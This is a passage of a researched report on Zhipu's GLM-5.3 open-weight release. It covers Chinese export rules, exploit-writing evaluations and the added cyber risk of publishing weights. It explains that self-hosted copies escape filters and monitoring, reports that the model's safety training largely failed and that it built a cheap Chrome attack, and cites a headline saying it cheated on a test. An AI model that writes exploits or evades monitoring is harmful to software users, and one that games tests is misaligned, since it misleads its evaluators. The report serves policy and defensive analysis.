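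The August delay was probably both a safety measure and a sales advantage. Zhipu named a specific danger, gave security partners access and published the weights when it said it would. It has given no date for the GLM-5.4 weights, and it has already decided the model is safe enough to sell through other companies. The delay will look more commercial the longer Zhipu keeps the weights private without publishing test results.

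### Beijing's draft export rules

Zhipu may soon also need to consider the Chinese government's wishes. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in July, said that the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Two people familiar with the meetings said the talks covered both closed and more open models. Officials had not settled on any rules, and the limits might apply only to future models.

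Reuters also described a proposal from a group of Chinese legal experts who met in May. Under the proposal, developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, but more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive models would either be barred from public release or restricted to use inside China. The proposal was published in a court journal as advice and was not government policy.

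On 16 October, the government published a formal draft revision of China's list of banned or restricted exports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the draft would add 40 technologies, and that the government calls the revision routine and not aimed at any country. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, including large models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. The draft would ban exporting models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict models trained on "important data", whatever their size. Public comments closed on 15 November.

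An account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that foreigners could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, even if the models were on the list. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the government wants more oversight when a company transfers the underlying technology or lets someone run it on servers abroad. The CCTV-affiliated account also said that two of Zhipu's competitors, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had already registered and could release models openly and license them overseas, but it did not name Zhipu as having registered.

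So Beijing is considering limits on open releases but has not proposed a total ban. The draft came too late to explain the GLM-5.3 delay. The meetings that Reuters reported came before it, but they did not stop Zhipu from publishing the weights in August. GLM-5.4 came out eight days after the comment period closed, so Zhipu could be waiting for clearance or for the final rules. There is no direct evidence of this, and Zhipu has cited only safety.

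If the rules take effect in this form, selling API access abroad will be simpler for Zhipu than publishing weights. The rules could also complicate deals like the one with Bedrock if Amazon runs the model on its own servers outside China. Zhipu may soon have to decide whether to publish the weights of GLM-5.5. Its managers expect to launch that model in December with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as its current base model (Lü Qian, 2026, *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*).

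## How much risk do the released weights add?

After Zhipu published the GLM-5.3 weights in August 2026, anyone with enough hardware could run a model that writes working exploits. Most of the safeguards Zhipu built for the model ran on the company's own servers and didn't apply to copies run elsewhere.

### Which safeguards survive publication

At the launch, Zhipu said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, according to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. It designed these measures to allow bug fixing, security teaching and authorised testing.

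Of the safeguards on a model, only its safety training is part of the weights. Suppose someone asks GLM-5.3 to break into a hospital's network. If the request comes through Zhipu's API, a filter can block it, a monitor can stop the job halfway, and Zhipu can close the account. If the person runs the model on a private server, the only obstacle is the model's tendency to refuse. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said in its July assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists hostile prompts.

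Releasing the weights also ended Zhipu's control over who could use the model's most dangerous abilities. At launch, Zhipu offered the exploit features only to vetted partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Companies that host the weights can add their own screening, but Zhipu's licence review covers only the largest cloud providers.

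If Zhipu later finds a flaw in its safeguards, it can fix the hosted model but not the copies people have already downloaded. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads on Zhipu's model card in one month, though many are probably repeats.

The safety training built into the released weights offered little protection. Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that GLM-5.3's safeguards failed in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while safeguarded Claude models withstood the same attacks.

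### How good GLM-5.3 is at attacking software

Several of the evaluations use ExploitBench, a test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. As Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, then has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. A program runs the result and checks it for 16 capabilities, which range from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution).

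Zhipu's model card lists a score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 and 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Each score is the percentage of 16 capabilities that the model achieved on a flaw across three pooled runs, averaged over all the flaws. A model could score 50 by achieving eight capabilities on every flaw without ever finishing an exploit.

In Anthropic's study of 29 September, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, a rate of 12.2%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected security partners since April, produced 56, or 13.7%. These rates are far below 54.4% because Anthropic gave no credit for partial progress and counted every attempt separately instead of pooling runs. The six-exploit gap between the models is small enough to be due to chance.

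| Tester | How it counted | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Capabilities, pooled over three runs | 54.4% | GLM-5.2: 24.4% |
| CAISI | Capabilities, best of three tries | About 61% (9.8 of 16) | Not given here |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Capabilities, one try | 52.1% (8.34 of 16) | GLM-5.2: 21.0% |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits per attempt | 12.2% | Mythos Preview: 13.7% |

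CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is NIST's unit for testing AI models. On 17 September, before Anthropic published its study, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

Japan's AI Safety Institute almost concluded the opposite. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). According to the logs, GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 flaws. After the institute changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the test, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. The institute published the results on 30 October.

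That false start matters for any developer who tests a model before publishing it, because a dangerous model can look harmless with the wrong settings. Attackers who have the weights can keep adjusting the settings for as long as they like.

After the correction, GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on eight flaws, with arbitrary code execution on seven of them, and GLM-5.2 reached it on none. Seven out of 41 is 17%, reasonably close to Anthropic's 12.2% for so few attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model on general sale, averaged 5.22 points and reached the top tier once. But that average is identical to the figure the institute published on 2 October, so the institute probably did not rerun Opus with the new settings, and the comparison may favor GLM-5.3.

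The institute warned against reading too much into the scores. It tested V8 on its own, whereas a real browser has further barriers between a web page and the rest of the computer. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen patches or exploits for them during training.

Anthropic reported a result closer to a real attack. According to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026), the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Zhipu's API prices. The site also says CAISI's tests support Anthropic's conclusions, but CAISI published twelve days earlier, so its assessment was not a check on that attack.

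The security firm Irregular tested models on whole attacks, in which a model has to break into a simulated network, move between machines and extract data. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none of them, as Pogorelec reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Because one success was enough to count a scenario as completed, the result gives little indication of how often an attacker would succeed. GLM-5.3 also still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

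In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on code it had memorized in training. High scores on well-known software may therefore overstate how well the model would do on private code. This limitation matters less for attackers, who often target well-known software.

Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in showing that a cheaper rival is dangerous. But Zhipu's own scores, CAISI and Japan's institute all support Anthropic's main finding, that GLM-5.3 is far better at exploits than earlier open-weight models. Irregular's test, which recorded no refusals, is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the safeguards are weak.

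GLM-5.3 is nearly level with Mythos Preview only on Anthropic's count. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a broader index from the research group Epoch AI and places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two measures may differ because GLM-5.3 is better at writing exploits than at other cyber tasks.

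### The case for publishing the weights

Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restrictions on access to Mythos Preview. According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Price matters because many of these teams have little money. In the Japanese test, first measurable progress on a flaw cost an average of $3.70 with GLM-5.3, compared with $7.26 with Opus 4.8. Fasano and colleagues also accept that defenders can benefit from the model.

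The strongest evidence of benefit is Zhipu's own record of 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, which eWeek reported at the launch. If most are real and developers fix them, the software will be safer for everyone who uses it.

A count of reported flaws can mislead, however. As noze points out, in the paper behind CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, human review of 759 raw crashes confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. Zhipu's 2,436 entries are not raw crashes, so the same ratio need not apply, but the number that developers have confirmed and fixed matters more than the total.

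Zhipu also found these flaws before it published the weights. It launched OpenVuln alongside the model, as a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A volunteer who maintains a small open-source library could get much of the benefit from that service without Zhipu giving up control of the model.

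The weights are more useful to defenders who cannot rely on a hosted service. For example, a bank with its own copy can check its payment software without sending the source code to a Chinese company. No vendor can withdraw that copy, and the US restriction on Fable 5 showed foreign users in June why that matters. However, no vendor can withdraw a criminal group's copy either.

Publication also allows outside scrutiny. Irregular tested the officially released weights, and nobody needed Zhipu's approval to publish an unflattering result. Closed models can get it too. NIST describes CAISI tests of American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which the public versions do not allow, but this kind of access depends on the developer's cooperation. The weakness of Zhipu's approach was that CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's institute all published their findings after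 the release, when Zhipu could no longer respond by keeping the weights private.

Defenders also need more time than attackers to benefit from the same model. A defender must confirm a flaw, write a patch and get users to install it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026) that much of the real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but that some users have not yet patched. Attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw. GLM-5.3 improved most on ExploitBench, which likewise gives a model a patch and an unpatched program. Its ExploitBench score more than doubled, while its CyberGym score rose only from 77.2 to 84.5.

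### What attackers could already do

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what other tools already allow. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues applied this idea to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found too little research at the time to measure this risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. The evaluations of GLM-5.3 fill part of that gap by comparing the model with those that attackers already had.

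Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without such a model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had been free to download since June and cost roughly half as much to run as comparable American models. Given these alternatives, a state agency with its own exploit writers probably gained little from GLM-5.3.

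A criminal group without such experts gained more. GLM-5.2 never reached the top tier in the Japanese test, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2 on ExploitBench in Zhipu's figures, while two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored above 75. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploits. Both companies can also monitor how customers use those models. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that attackers have most to gain from models they can run privately, because they can use them unmonitored at every stage of a break-in.

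Running GLM-5.3 privately takes a large server. The model has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter the weights fill about 753 gigabytes. Eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, with 141 gigabytes each, can hold them. Few individuals own such a server, but an organised group can rent one. Japan's institute also cites a report of attackers installing an open-weight model in a hijacked cloud account, which gave them the hardware for free.

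Buying access from a host is even cheaper. The institute estimated that GLM-5.3's attempts at all 41 flaws cost $679, or about $17 each, and took 74 hours. That price would not deter a criminal, but a host can screen requests and close accounts, so its safeguards matter for attackers who cannot run the model themselves.

The release also shortened the time that defenders had to prepare. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, according to Fasano and colleagues. In late May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. If Anthropic's comparison is right, GLM-5.3 made exploit writing of that standard publicly available in three months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already measured GLM-5.2 at four to seven months behind the best closed models,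 down from six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

On this evidence, the released weights probably added risk, some of it temporary. If Zhipu had not released them, another developer would probably have published a similar model within months. Until then, groups without their own experts would have had to use weaker open models or closed ones that somebody else monitored. Zhipu's two-week delay added little to the defenders' head start.

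Records of actual attacks are a poor guide to the size of this risk. Saxe cites Anthropic's reports on criminals and spies who used AI to run attacks, which show that keeping a model closed does not prevent misuse. But Anthropic could study those attacks because the attackers used its service. If an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on a private server, Zhipu has no logs to examine, so misuse could be common even if few cases are reported.
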